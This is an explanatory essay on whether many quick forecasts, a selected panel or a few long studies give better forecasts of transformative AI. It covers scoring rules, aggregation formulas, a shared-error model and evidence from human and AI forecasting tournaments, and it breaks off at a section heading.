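# Many quick forecasts or a few careful ones: effort, selection and aggregation in forecasting transformative AI

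## What is being compared, and how are forecasts scored and combined?

Forecasts of transformative AI (TAI) estimate when artificial intelligence will change the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did, and what it will do then. Most come from large online crowds, whose members answer a question in minutes; from panels of specialists or people with good forecasting records, who spend hours or days on it; or from a few researchers who have each spent months on one question and published a model or a long argument. Their answers differ a great deal. The event may be years or decades away, so anyone who uses these forecasts has to decide which method to trust more before knowing who was right.

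A funder who can pay for 1,000 hours of forecasters' time could buy 2,000 half-hour forecasts, 50 forecasts of 20 hours each, or two 500-hour studies, though in practice the hours would not all cost the same. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, compares large crowds with small groups of high scorers, but acknowledges that its data cannot show whether twice as many people would do better than the same people working twice as hard. A commenter there described the realistic choice as five very good forecasters at $200 an hour or 200 anonymous people who would work for very little, and had never seen good data on that choice.

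### The case for each option

People who favour the 2,000 quick forecasts rely on errors cancelling. Each forecaster brings some information and some bias, and if the biases point in different directions, they largely disappear in the average while the information stays. Metaculus explains its own combined forecast this way, but adds the condition that the whole group must not lean the same way. Using a crowd also means that nobody needs to know in advance who is right, whereas a funder who buys two long studies has to pick two authors before seeing any outcome, and may pick badly. But the crowd may not meet Metaculus's condition, because two thousand people with half an hour each, who have all read the same news, could easily miss the same thing.

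The 50 forecasts of 20 hours are a compromise. Twenty hours is enough to read a long report and argue about it, and 50 people are enough for a good deal of their individual error to cancel out. The funder can also choose the 50, usually from domain experts, who know the subject, or superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses "superforecasters" for people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, and for people whom the company Good Judgment later added for high accuracy on its public platform. The tournament and the platform both dealt mainly with geopolitics, which is the obvious weakness of the credential here. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warns that skill at forecasting near-term current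 events may not carry over to distant and radically novel ones.

For the two long studies, the bluntest advocate is Eli Lifland, a co-founder of the forecasting group Samotsvety. In a 2022 post for Samotsvety, Lifland ranked forecasts of existential risk from AI (the risk that it kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects) by how much weight to give them when deferring to others:

1. individuals with great judgement who have spent a very long time on the question, such as Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, each the author of a long report on advanced AI;
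2. Samotsvety's own aggregate, meaning the single forecast computed from its members' answers;
3. an aggregate of superforecasters;
4. individual AI experts with great judgement who have not spent that long on the question.

Lifland gave little weight to everything else, including Metaculus and surveys of AI researchers. The main complaint about Metaculus was "the incentives to make very shallow forecasts on a ton of questions", and Lifland guessed that fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. A lesser complaint was that anyone can open an account and count towards the result. Lifland thought most AI researchers do not see forecasting very powerful AI as their job, and so discounted the surveys.

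This is one person's ranking, with no scores behind it, and Lifland admits to a possible bias in placing Samotsvety above other superforecasters. It also mixes effort with ability, since the top place requires both. It comes closest to isolating effort when it compares people who studied the question at length with AI experts of similar judgement who did not. Lifland was least sure where to put those experts, and thought they might belong as high as second. So although the ranking firmly places long study by the right person first, it gives little indication of how much of that person's advantage comes from the hours spent.

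The objection to commissioning only two studies is that if both authors make the same mistake, no one else in the sample can offset it.

### Four sources of forecasts

Metaculus is a website where thousands of people, mostly unpaid, put probabilities on future events and revise them as often as they like. AI is one of its main subjects. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started the site. Its main combined forecast, the Community Prediction, is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

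The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Bridget Williams and the institute count 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Some of the institute's other posts, including *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, instead give 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants worked through four stages and were rewarded for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* puts the number of questions at 172.

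Samotsvety is a small team that began by competing together on a forecasting platform and then invited others with strong records. Eleven members contributed to its 2022 AI forecasts. Most had at least read Carlsmith's report, which the group discussed section by section over several weekly meetings. Some members joined through social connections, and Samotsvety acknowledges that this tilts the group towards effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk.

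The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the same institute's monthly survey, which began in June 2025 and should run for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, and the Forecasting Research Institute adds 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In the first three rounds, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. Each survey has several questions, so the funder's half-hour forecast would take longer than a typical participant spends on one question.

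### What the questions ask

Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most or all human intellectual work, rather than TAI. Each survey defines AGI differently. Metaculus's best-known AGI question sets four conditions, including some skill with robots. 80,000 Hours finds that definition too strict, because robotics lags behind other abilities and could delay the date, but also too lax, because a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs. For its 2022 forecasts, Samotsvety used a definition closer to TAI than to a test of ability. It came from the FTX Foundation, a philanthropic fund, and required a transformation as deep as the one that cheap AI substitutes for all human labour would bring.

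LEAP's wording in spring 2026 was more exact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same post gives a different threshold, "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks.

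Forecasting questions also differ in who judges whether AGI exists. The LEAP question depends on whether more than half of the panel agrees that it does, while one XPT question depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms it by 2030. Two groups could therefore publish dates years apart while expecting much the same future.

### Scoring a forecast

A question is resolved when its outcome is known, which allows its forecasts to be scored. Metaculus sets a question aside without scoring its forecasts if reports of the outcome conflict or if events have overturned an assumption in the question's wording.

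The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Someone who believes 80% and reports it has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting 70% or 90% instead raises it to 0.17, which is worse. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper", and many simpler rules lack it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of scoring people by the probability they gave to whatever happened, with higher scores being better.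 Under that rule, a forecaster asked whether a fair die will show a six does better on average by answering 5% than by answering the true 17%.

The Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities, though, and forecasts of AI catastrophe often involve them. Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, although one of them thought the event ten times as likely. Their logarithmic scores differ much more, at −4.6 and −6.9. This score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so higher is better. Metaculus prefers it because it separates such forecasts.

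A scoring system also affects how people spend their time. Until late 2023, the main score on Metaculus was a points total. Lifland says this rewarded predicting many questions, and Metaculus says the same in its account of the reform. One of the new rankings still rewards this. Another averages each person's performance relative to other forecasters, to reward people who concentrate on fewer questions, but anyone who has predicted fewer than 40 gets zeros for the missing ones. Metaculus also averages scores over the life of each question, so a person who thinks hard once and never returns can do badly for failing to update, as the platform acknowledges. These scoring rules don't change who may join the crowd.

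### Combining several forecasts

Suppose five people give an event probabilities of 1%, 2%, 3%, 20% and 30%. The median, or middle value, is 3%, and the arithmetic mean is 11.2%. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. With five forecasts, this is the fifth root of the product of their odds. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, called log-odds, and converting back gives the same answer.

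| Forecast | Odds, p/(1 − p) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 | −4.60 |
| 2% | 0.0204 | −3.89 |
| 3% | 0.0309 | −3.48 |
| 20% | 0.2500 | −1.39 |
| 30% | 0.4286 | −0.85 |

The log-odds average −2.84, which corresponds to odds of 0.058 and a probability of about 5.5%. The same five opinions yield 3%, 5.5% or 11.2%, and the highest is nearly four times the lowest.

Forecasting groups use different formulas. Metaculus and LEAP rely mainly on medians. Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest, which would give 5.1% in this example. Part of any gap between two published aggregates may come from the choice of formula, even without weighting for skill or effort.

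The best formula depends on why the forecasters disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean for a case that should be familiar to the funder, in which one expert is right, the others add nothing, and nobody knows which expert is which. The essay also shows that averaging log-odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. If exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two, averaging their log-odds gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of only 97%. Murphy and colleagues switch from medians to averages for a similar reason when LEAP's panellists divide 100% among several scenarios.

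The geometric mean of odds has a different advantage. If new evidence doubles every forecaster's odds, the pooled odds double too, which is how a single consistent forecaster would update. The arithmetic mean lacks this property and barely responds to differences among very small probabilities. If the most sceptical of the five people moves from 1% to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean falls from 11.2% to 11.0%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 5.5% to 2.3%. This sensitivity is useful when the sceptic has strong evidence, but *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that it also lets one unreliable source shift the aggregate by any amount.

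Two examples from readers of that essay show why the choice of formula depends on the effort behind each forecast. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth, who is confused, says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket seem well worth buying. The median stays at 1 in 100 million, and the geometric mean of odds is around 1 in 20 million. In the second, ten people estimate the chance that a person will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and again say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks the sequence up in a database, finds it in every known variant of the virus behind COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. Here the median and the geometric mean are far from the only answer that anyone researched. The ten numbers are the same in both cases,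 so nobody could choose the right formula without knowing how the tenth person reached their answer.

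## When does adding forecasters make the average more accurate?

Adding forecasters helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Jack Treynor, an investment analyst, asked 56 students to guess how many jelly beans were in a jar that held 850. Their average guess was 871, and only one student came closer. Treynor then advised the class to allow for the air space at the top of the jar and for the plastic being thinner than glass. The new guesses averaged 979, an error of 15% according to Mind Matters (2020). Every student had heard the same advice and adjusted in the same direction, so averaging couldn't cancel the error. Adding more students who had heard the advice probably wouldn't have made the average much more accurate.

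### The error of an average

Suppose n people forecast the same quantity. Each person's error is the sum of a bias b, shared by the whole group, and a personal deviation, which averages zero and has variance σ². The correlation between any two people's deviations is ρ, which is 0 if the deviations are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical.

The error of the group's average is b plus the average of the n deviations, so its expected square is b² plus the variance of that average. To get the variance, start with the sum of the deviations. Each of the n people contributes σ², and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of people contributes ρσ². Dividing the total by n² gives:

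expected squared error = b² + σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

The same expression can be rearranged as:

expected squared error = b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Only the last term contains n, so it shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows. The rest, b² + ρσ², is the shared error, which remains however many people join. The b² term comes from a bias that persists from one question to the next, such as a habit of expecting technology to arrive too late. The ρσ² term comes from shared errors that vary by question, as when one misleading news story pushes everybody's forecast up this month and a different story pushes it down the next. If ρ is 0.2, averaging an infinitely large crowd removes no more personal error than averaging five fully independent people would.

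An invented example shows how much this matters. Forecasters estimate a probability, and each error is the difference in log-odds between their estimate and the one an ideally informed forecaster would give. The outcome itself can't be the target because it is either 0% or 100%, and neither has finite log-odds.

A crowd of 200 quick forecasters has σ = 1.5, a correlation of ρ = 0.2 and an upward bias of b = 1.0. If the right answer is 10%, that bias alone would move the crowd to 23%. A careful panel of five has σ = 1.0 and a smaller bias of b = 0.5, which would move 10% to about 15%. The panel's members have read the same reports and talked to each other, so their correlation is higher, at ρ = 0.4.

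- Crowd: 1.0² + 1.5² × (1 + 199 × 0.2)/200 = 1.00 + 0.46 = 1.46
- Panel: 0.5² + 1.0² × (1 + 4 × 0.4)/5 = 0.25 + 0.52 = 0.77

The panel wins easily with a fortieth of the people. But if the crowd's bias were also 0.5, its error would fall to 0.71 and it would win narrowly. The two tie when the crowd's bias is about 0.56, which is hardly more than the panel's. Changing the number of forecasters has much less effect:

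| Number of forecasters | Quick crowd, b = 1.0 | Quick crowd, b = 0.5 | Careful panel, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.81 | 1.06 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 1.49 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 1.46 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 2,000 | 1.45 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

With equal bias, the quick crowd needs 26 people to overtake the panel of five. With a bias of 1.0, it can never overtake the panel, even if its members are fully independent, because the squared bias alone is 1.00. A funder who paid for 2,000 quick forecasts instead of 200 would gain almost nothing in either case. These numbers are made up, and other values of σ and ρ would change the crowd size needed, but in any version the choice between a large crowd and a small panel depends mostly on how much error the members of each group share.

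Nobody can measure the shared error from forecasts of an event that hasn't happened. The variance among a group's forecasts estimates (1 − ρ)σ², the part that averaging removes. Two hundred people who nearly agree may all be close to the truth or all have made the same mistake.

### Where shared error could come from

Olsson and Loveday (2015), in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods*, list fields where researchers have found that experts' judgements are positively correlated, including sports predictions, sales forecasts and doctors' estimates of whether intensive-care patients will survive. The usual explanation is that experts have similar data, education and training. Imitation can also make judgements correlated. Olsson and Loveday give the example of doctors who, until the 1960s, routinely removed children's tonsils, often unnecessarily, because each had little information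 and followed the others.

Forecasters answering AI questions could share errors for several reasons. Nearly everyone who follows the subject sees the same product launches and benchmark results, so an over-hyped launch could pull many forecasts towards early dates at once. Forecasters may also rely on the same published estimates. Most of Samotsvety's forecasters read Carlsmith's report, as diligent forecasters should, but any who miss a mistake in it will carry that mistake into their own forecasts. People who start from base rates for how fast earlier technologies changed the economy are likely to choose the same few precedents, and if AI turns out to be unlike those precedents, their forecasts will all be wrong in the same direction.

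Seeing other people's answers can also influence forecasters. Metaculus shows its users a Community Prediction, and Nikos Bosse, who works for the platform, found in the Metaculus Journal that they tend to predict closer to it as they gain experience. They could be learning or just copying. People who ask for advice often influence the answer by revealing their own estimate. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, an article from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes an experiment in which people sought a second opinion about the height of a building. Given a list of questions to choose from, 40% picked one that revealed their own estimate.

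The psychologist Robin Hogarth showed in 1978 that the accuracy of a panel's average depends on both its members' expertise and their independence. Less expert but independent judges can therefore beat a more expert panel whose members tend to make the same errors (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*). This is the best argument for a large and varied crowd on a subject like AI, where the experts read each other. But the argument only holds if the crowd is independent, and amateurs who take their views from the experts would not be.

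Discussion makes people's errors more alike, but the evidence on whether forecasters should be kept apart is mixed. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked a live audience to estimate eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and then had groups of five discuss half of them and agree on an answer. The audience numbered more than 4,000, according to the radio station WBGO (2018). Averaging the agreed answers of as few as four groups beat averaging the whole crowd's individual estimates. In terms of the formula, discussion must have reduced bias or individual variance by more than enough to offset the extra correlation and the smaller number of estimates. Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, finds the result compelling but would like another team to repeat it, and points out that the groups had only about a minute for each discussion. People can also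 reason about a tower's height and may half remember it, but they have no memory of the date of TAI to draw on.

### Crowd size on Metaculus

In *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, published by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the volunteer Charles Dillon tested how the number of forecasters affects accuracy. He scored the Community Prediction on resolved yes-or-no questions that had lasted less than a year, using the prediction from a quarter of the way through each question, before late news could settle the answer. The post gives a total of 626 questions, but the groups in its main table add up to 825.

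Each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score about 0.012 lower. Going from 8 forecasters to 128 takes four doublings, for an expected improvement of about 0.048. That is roughly the difference between a well-calibrated forecaster who says 73% and one who says 82%. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 73% chance happen 73% of the time. The estimate is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the change per doubling is −0.026 to +0.002, so the data are just about compatible with no effect.

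Comparing different questions also has an obvious problem, which is that popular questions may be easier. Dillon therefore followed individual questions as more people joined. On 163 questions that ended up with between 32 and 90 forecasters, the average Brier score moved like this:

| Forecasters so far | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.236 |
| 4 | 0.232 |
| 8 | 0.197 |
| 16 | 0.193 |
| 32 | 0.179 |

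The first eight forecasters produced most of the gain in accuracy. On 30 busier questions, the score improved from 0.198 with 8 forecasters to 0.173 with 90, though it got worse for a while in between. These figures probably overstate the benefit of large crowds, since the later forecasters had also seen later news. Dillon concluded that the average forecast from 10 people deserves about as much trust as one from 30.

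Dillon also looked for herding, suspecting that people were copying the median to collect points. If they were, the spread of forecasts should have narrowed as more people joined. The spread barely changed, with the middle half of the forecasts covering about 22 percentage points with 4 forecasters and 21 with 32. This is decent evidence against a growing amount of copying on the site. It doesn't show whether people had all read the same article before they arrived, because that would shift everyone's forecasts without narrowing the spread.

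Bosse had individual forecasts, which Dillon did not, and used them to compare groups of different sizes on the same question, so that differences in difficulty between questions could not distort the comparison. For each question with at least 150 forecasters in its first quarter, Bosse drew random samples of 5, 10, 20, 50 and more people, recomputed the Community Prediction from each sample, and repeated this 5,000 times. Accuracy improved roughly with the logarithm of the sample size. Going from 100 people to 200 gave almost as large a percentage improvement as going from 10 to 20, though Bosse thought the gains probably did diminish somewhat. Results also became much more consistent as samples grew to about 30 people, but only slightly more consistent beyond that.

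A logarithmic curve implies a surprisingly large benefit from adding people to an already large crowd, because each doubling reduces error by the same amount. According to the formula, going from 100 to 200 people should remove only a tenth as much squared error as going from 10 to 20. Part of the explanation may be that the Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, so 200 people's forecasts do not count equally. Bosse identified another likely cause, which is that a small sample often misses the newest forecasts, while a large one nearly always includes some. Newer forecasts tend to be better because less time remains. Bosse therefore suspected that the analysis somewhat overstates the benefit of adding forecasters. The analysis also shows only what happens when a question gains more people like those already there, whereas advertising it on social media could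 bring in quite different people.

The same caution applies to Bosse's Metaculus Journal study of how much each forecaster adds. Bosse removed one forecaster at a time from every question and recomputed the crowd's Brier score. More than 90% of contributions changed it by 2% or less. The average contribution improved the crowd's forecast, even though the average user made it slightly worse, because a minority of prolific users made many of the contributions and most users who had forecast at least 100 questions helped. A good personal score was an imperfect guide to who helped. Someone who copies the crowd scores well and adds nothing. If the crowd wrongly says 90%, someone who says 5% may score badly but still move the crowd's forecast in the right direction.

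### Choosing a smaller crowd

If some forecasters help more than others, it may be better to average only the good ones. *The wisdom of select crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2014) makes the standard case for this. It compares three strategies on 90 data sets from economic forecasting and psychology experiments: averaging everybody, following the person with the best record, and averaging a few people with good records. In a talk on the work, Soll (2013) recommended ranking people by recent performance and averaging the top five. That strategy did well across a wide range of conditions, while the other two were each unreliable in some. Olsson and Loveday read the paper's results as showing that accuracy was best with 5 to 13 people.

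Averaging a small group of forecasters chosen for recent performance improves only modestly on averaging everyone. In an early draft based on fewer data sets, Mannes and colleagues compared both methods with the average individual forecaster. For six US economic indicators, averaging all the professional forecasters cut the error by 21%, averaging small groups chosen on recent performance cut it by 26%, and following the single most recent winner cut it by 15%. On 40 sets of laboratory estimates, small groups chosen on the last question alone did no better than the whole crowd. They did better when chosen on a longer record, but the average small group's advantage was still not statistically significant.

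Relying on the one forecaster with the best record was a poor strategy throughout, which should worry anyone planning to commission just one or two long studies. Mannes and colleagues give the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of about 50 economists in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey for the second half of 2005. In the next six months, his forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

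Soll's later account for the Fuqua School of Business reports that when the researchers picked economists at random, the average forecast of a larger group was always more accurate. When they ranked the economists by their performance over the previous five quarters, the average of the top ten was more accurate than the average of the whole group, and adding more economists to the top ten made it less accurate. So adding forecasters helps when nobody knows who is good, but it can make the average less accurate if the best forecasters can be identified.

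The clearest large-scale example comes from fantasy football. In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* (2014), Goldstein, McAfee and Suri studied an online game in which managers pick teams of real English Premier League players. Each week, every manager names one player as captain, and that player's points count double. The researchers treated each choice of captain as a vote. They predicted the skill of 61,635 managers using only earlier seasons, then calculated how many points groups of different sizes would have earned from their most popular captains over the 2012/13 season.

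Copying one random manager's choice of captains would have earned 212 points. Following the vote of all 61,635 managers would have earned about 280, roughly the same as following 30 or more picked at random. Groups of the best managers would have earned more than 300 points at every size up to 10,000, even though 93% of those 10,000 managers scored less than that with their own captains. A selected crowd can therefore beat the full one and still be very large. The researchers chose the groups before looking at the season's results, which makes this a fairer test than many.

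Goldstein and colleagues add a simple model of why larger crowds can be less accurate. Managers vote independently on which of two players is better. The best manager is right 80% of the time, and the advantage over a coin toss shrinks by 2% from each manager to the next, so everyone is at least slightly better than chance. A majority vote is most accurate with 61 managers. Each additional manager adds very little knowledge but nearly as much noise as anyone else, and a vote of 10,000 is less reliable than the best manager alone. Since the model has no shared error, it shows that a large crowd can fail simply because knowledge is scarce. That seems a realistic worry for forecasts of when AI will transform the economy.

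Bosse got a less favourable result for selecting forecasters on Metaculus. For each of 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters, Bosse ranked the forecasters by their record before the question opened, then recomputed the Community Prediction from the best 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30, and separately from the rest. The full crowd almost always beat the top-ranked group. The best five also lost to the rest. Groups of 20 or more beat the rest on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but lost on average on questions with more forecasters. Removing the people with the worst records also made the crowd slightly less accurate.

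Several features of Metaculus could explain why selection worked for economists and fantasy managers but not here. The ranking used the site's old points system, which rewarded participation as well as accuracy, and new users started with a below-average score, so removing the "worst" people may mostly have removed newcomers. A median also doesn't depend on how extreme the worst forecasts are, so removing them helps less. Finally, forecasts were scored over the whole life of each question, which favors a group of 200, where somebody is usually updating, over ten excellent forecasters who all answer on one afternoon and soon fall behind events. A commenter suggested that this difference in updating might explain the entire result, and Bosse replied that it was probably at least a sizable part of it.

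That last advantage matters for a running forecast of next year's events, but much less to a funder who wants one good estimate of the date of TAI. Bosse's result is therefore a weaker argument for large crowds on that question. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), which compares prediction markets and forecasting polls, supports selecting forecasters. It found both systems equally good at identifying elite forecasters, and it advises managers to move towards small, select crowds.

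Choosing forecasters for what they add to the group seems to work better than choosing those with the best individual records, apparently because it avoids picking several who make the same mistakes. David Budescu and Eva Chen, in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, measured how much better or worse the crowd did with each person in it, and kept those who improved it. With 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 current events, this was more accurate than either an unweighted average or weighting by individual accuracy. Olsson and Loveday compared such methods on surveys of American and euro-zone economists. The most successful method started with everybody and repeatedly dropped the person whose removal most improved the group's past record. It ended with about ten people and an average squared error 26% below the whole crowd's. Taking those with the best individual records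 in the latest quarter reduced the error by 16%.

### From short-term questions to TAI

Almost all of this evidence concerns events less than two years away. Dillon excluded Metaculus questions lasting more than a year, after finding in earlier work that the site's forecasts were poorly calibrated at that range. Bosse's resampling had a similar limit. Neither analysis provides much evidence about how crowd size affects forecasts for the 2030s or 2040s.

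The arithmetic of independent errors also applies to TAI questions, because the formula doesn't depend on how far away the event is. The first few forecasters should improve the average a lot, and a few dozen should capture most of the benefit of averaging. The comparison between crowds and panels may not carry over, though. Shared error is probably a larger part of the total on distant questions, because forecasters have less specific evidence, rely more on the same few arguments, and have no outcome to correct them. Also, in a study of several hundred short-term questions, an error that everyone makes on one question has little effect on the average score. TAI is a single event, or at most a handful of closely connected ones, so there aren't hundreds of other questions to dilute a mistake that the whole crowd shares.

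Selection loses even more. Professional economists get new results every quarter, and the fantasy managers had records of up to six seasons. Nobody has a record of predicting transformative technologies, so a funder has to rank people on other kinds of questions. Even within economics, the 16% reduction in error disappeared when Olsson and Loveday ranked forecasters on their entire past instead of the latest quarter. Huang, Broomell and Golman describe the general trade-off in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*. A simple average includes less accurate judgements, but weights estimated from past data add their own errors. Because there is no past data on TAI, the case for a simple average is stronger than it is for inflation.

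For the funder, the 50-person panel therefore looks better than either extreme, as long as its members don't all think alike. Beyond that size, the money would be better spent on people with different information, such as chip engineers, economists who study how slowly firms adopt new tools, or forecasters who have never read the well-known reports. Panel members should also give their first answers before seeing anyone else's, since one hint was enough to make Treynor's students err in the same direction.

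## Does more effort make a forecast more accurate?

A funder who pays for a 20-hour forecast instead of a half-hour one assumes that the extra hours will improve it. That assumption contains three claims: that people who work harder are more accurate than people who don't, that the same person becomes more accurate by working harder, and that the gains continue as the hours grow from one to 20 or 500. Most of the evidence about people concerns only the first claim, which could be true even if the extra hours achieved nothing.

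### Forecasters who work harder

The best-known studies come from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited volunteers for IARPA's forecasting tournament. Mellers and colleagues (2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 world events over two years. The more accurate participants deliberated longer and updated their forecasts more often. They also scored higher on tests of cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

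Atanasov and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied how people updated their forecasts on almost 500 questions over four years. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes. The least skilled tended to reaffirm their first answer, or to leave it alone for a long time and then change it a lot. Karvetski and colleagues (2022) analysed forecasters' written rationales and found that better forecasters more often weighed opposing considerations and compared the question with similar past cases.

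These volunteers chose how long to work, so their hours partly reflect their ability and interest. Suppose accuracy depended only on ability, and able people enjoyed forecasting enough to spend an hour on a question instead of ten minutes. A study would find that the people who spent an hour were more accurate, even though the extra 50 minutes made no difference. Atanasov and colleagues found signs of this. Frequent updaters scored higher on tests of knowledge and open-mindedness. Those who moved in small steps scored higher on reasoning tests, and their advantage came from better initial forecasts. Success can also increase effort, since someone near the top of a leaderboard has more reason to log in again.

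Frequent updaters also benefit from newer information, as the later forecasters on Metaculus did. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied two seasons of a later IARPA tournament. On questions that lasted at least 12 weeks, average accuracy improved steadily towards the end, so someone who came back every week would have done better partly because some of their forecasts were made later.

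The same study compared ways of identifying good forecasters. Intelligence helped predict accuracy before anyone had a record, but past accuracy became the better predictor as questions resolved. Past accuracy could predict future accuracy because skill is mostly a fixed trait, or because effort matters a lot and people who work hard one year probably work hard the next.

### Training and teamwork

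The Good Judgment Project also ran experiments, which avoid most of these problems because able or enthusiastic people were no more likely than others to be trained. Forecasters chosen at random took a course in probabilistic reasoning that lasted less than an hour and taught habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened. Chang and colleagues (2016) found that the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the untrained group's across four years of tournaments. If the untrained group scored 0.20, for example, the trained group would have scored between 0.178 and 0.188.

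That is an excellent result for less than an hour of training, particularly since people could use the lesson on every later question. But the experiment varied what forecasters had learned and let them decide how long to work. Training may also have made some of them try harder, so the result may combine the effects of better methods and more effort. Even if the whole gain came from effort, the benefit of an hour spent learning to use base rates is little evidence of the value of a twentieth hour spent reading about chip supply.

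There is also randomised evidence for teamwork. Good Judgment is the company that grew out of the project, and its *Not So Fast* (2026) cites the project's trials as showing that teams consistently beat individuals. Team members share information, catch each other's mistakes and may work harder because others are watching. This evidence is a reasonable basis for funding teams, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from additional work.

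### Giving the same forecaster more effort

An experimenter can give the same AI model the same question several times and vary only its effort. Many large language models have a "reasoning effort" setting, which affects how much text the model generates to work through a problem before answering. More effort costs more money, but the model's ability and motivation stay the same.

Metaculus tested whether more effort improves forecasts in FutureEval, a series of tournaments for forecasting bots. A typical bot searches the news, passes what it finds to a language model and submits the model's forecast. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight pairs of its own bots with the same prompt. Each pair used the same model, with one bot running the standard version and the other using higher reasoning effort. The higher-effort bot won in all eight pairs. If effort made no difference and the pairs were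 independent, this would happen by chance once in 256 times, but the pairs were not fully independent because they answered the same questions.

The gain varied a lot between models. On a scale where zero is the average bot's performance, GPT-5.1 rose from 4.6 to 11.3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 6.2 to 8.9, and GPT-5.2 from 6.5 to 8.6.

In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 at all five of its effort settings. Their simulation replays the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time, and AI agents forecast the answers to 330 questions about that period. The questions don't list possible answers, so an agent has to think of them itself. Accuracy improved up to the second-highest effort setting but not beyond it. The test covered only one model and one set of questions, and later models may make better use of extra reasoning.

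A better method can replace some effort. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) compares two ways of running GPT-5.4 on 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. One agent just searched and reasoned, while the other had to break each question into explicit parts. At low effort, the first agent became much less accurate, but the structured one lost fairly little accuracy. At medium and high effort, the structured agent was still more accurate, with substantially fewer searches. The Good Judgment Project's training may have helped people similarly, by giving them a better procedure.

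Searching repeatedly also made a large difference in FutureSim. One day before each question resolved, Goel and colleagues either gave GPT-5.5 the articles from a single search on the question's title or let it keep searching and follow up on what it found. When it could keep searching, it put the highest probability on the right answer 31% of the time, twice as often as with a single search. The choice of search service seems to matter less. Metaculus tried eleven search arrangements with one model in its spring tournament and found no clearly best provider.

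The gain from searching may not carry over to TAI. The day before an event, a news article may come close to giving the answer, and a persistent searcher has a good chance of finding it, but no article published this year contains the date of TAI. Extra searching could still turn up useful evidence about chips, investment or past technologies, but the benefit would probably be smaller and much harder to measure.

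More work also can't be relied on to improve a forecast if the forecaster spends it defending an earlier answer. GPT-5.5 took about 3,700 steps over the whole simulation, revising its forecasts as news arrived, and ended with 25% of its top answers correct. When it started afresh on each question a day before the outcome, it got 31% correct, as mentioned above. Part of the difference probably came from handling one question at a time. But in another test, Goel and colleagues started five models from the weakest model's initial forecasts, and none recovered enough to do better than making no forecast at all. They also saw agents treat notes from earlier in the simulation as established facts. People who have spent months on one theory of AI progress may also hold on to their early conclusions.

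### Asking the same model again

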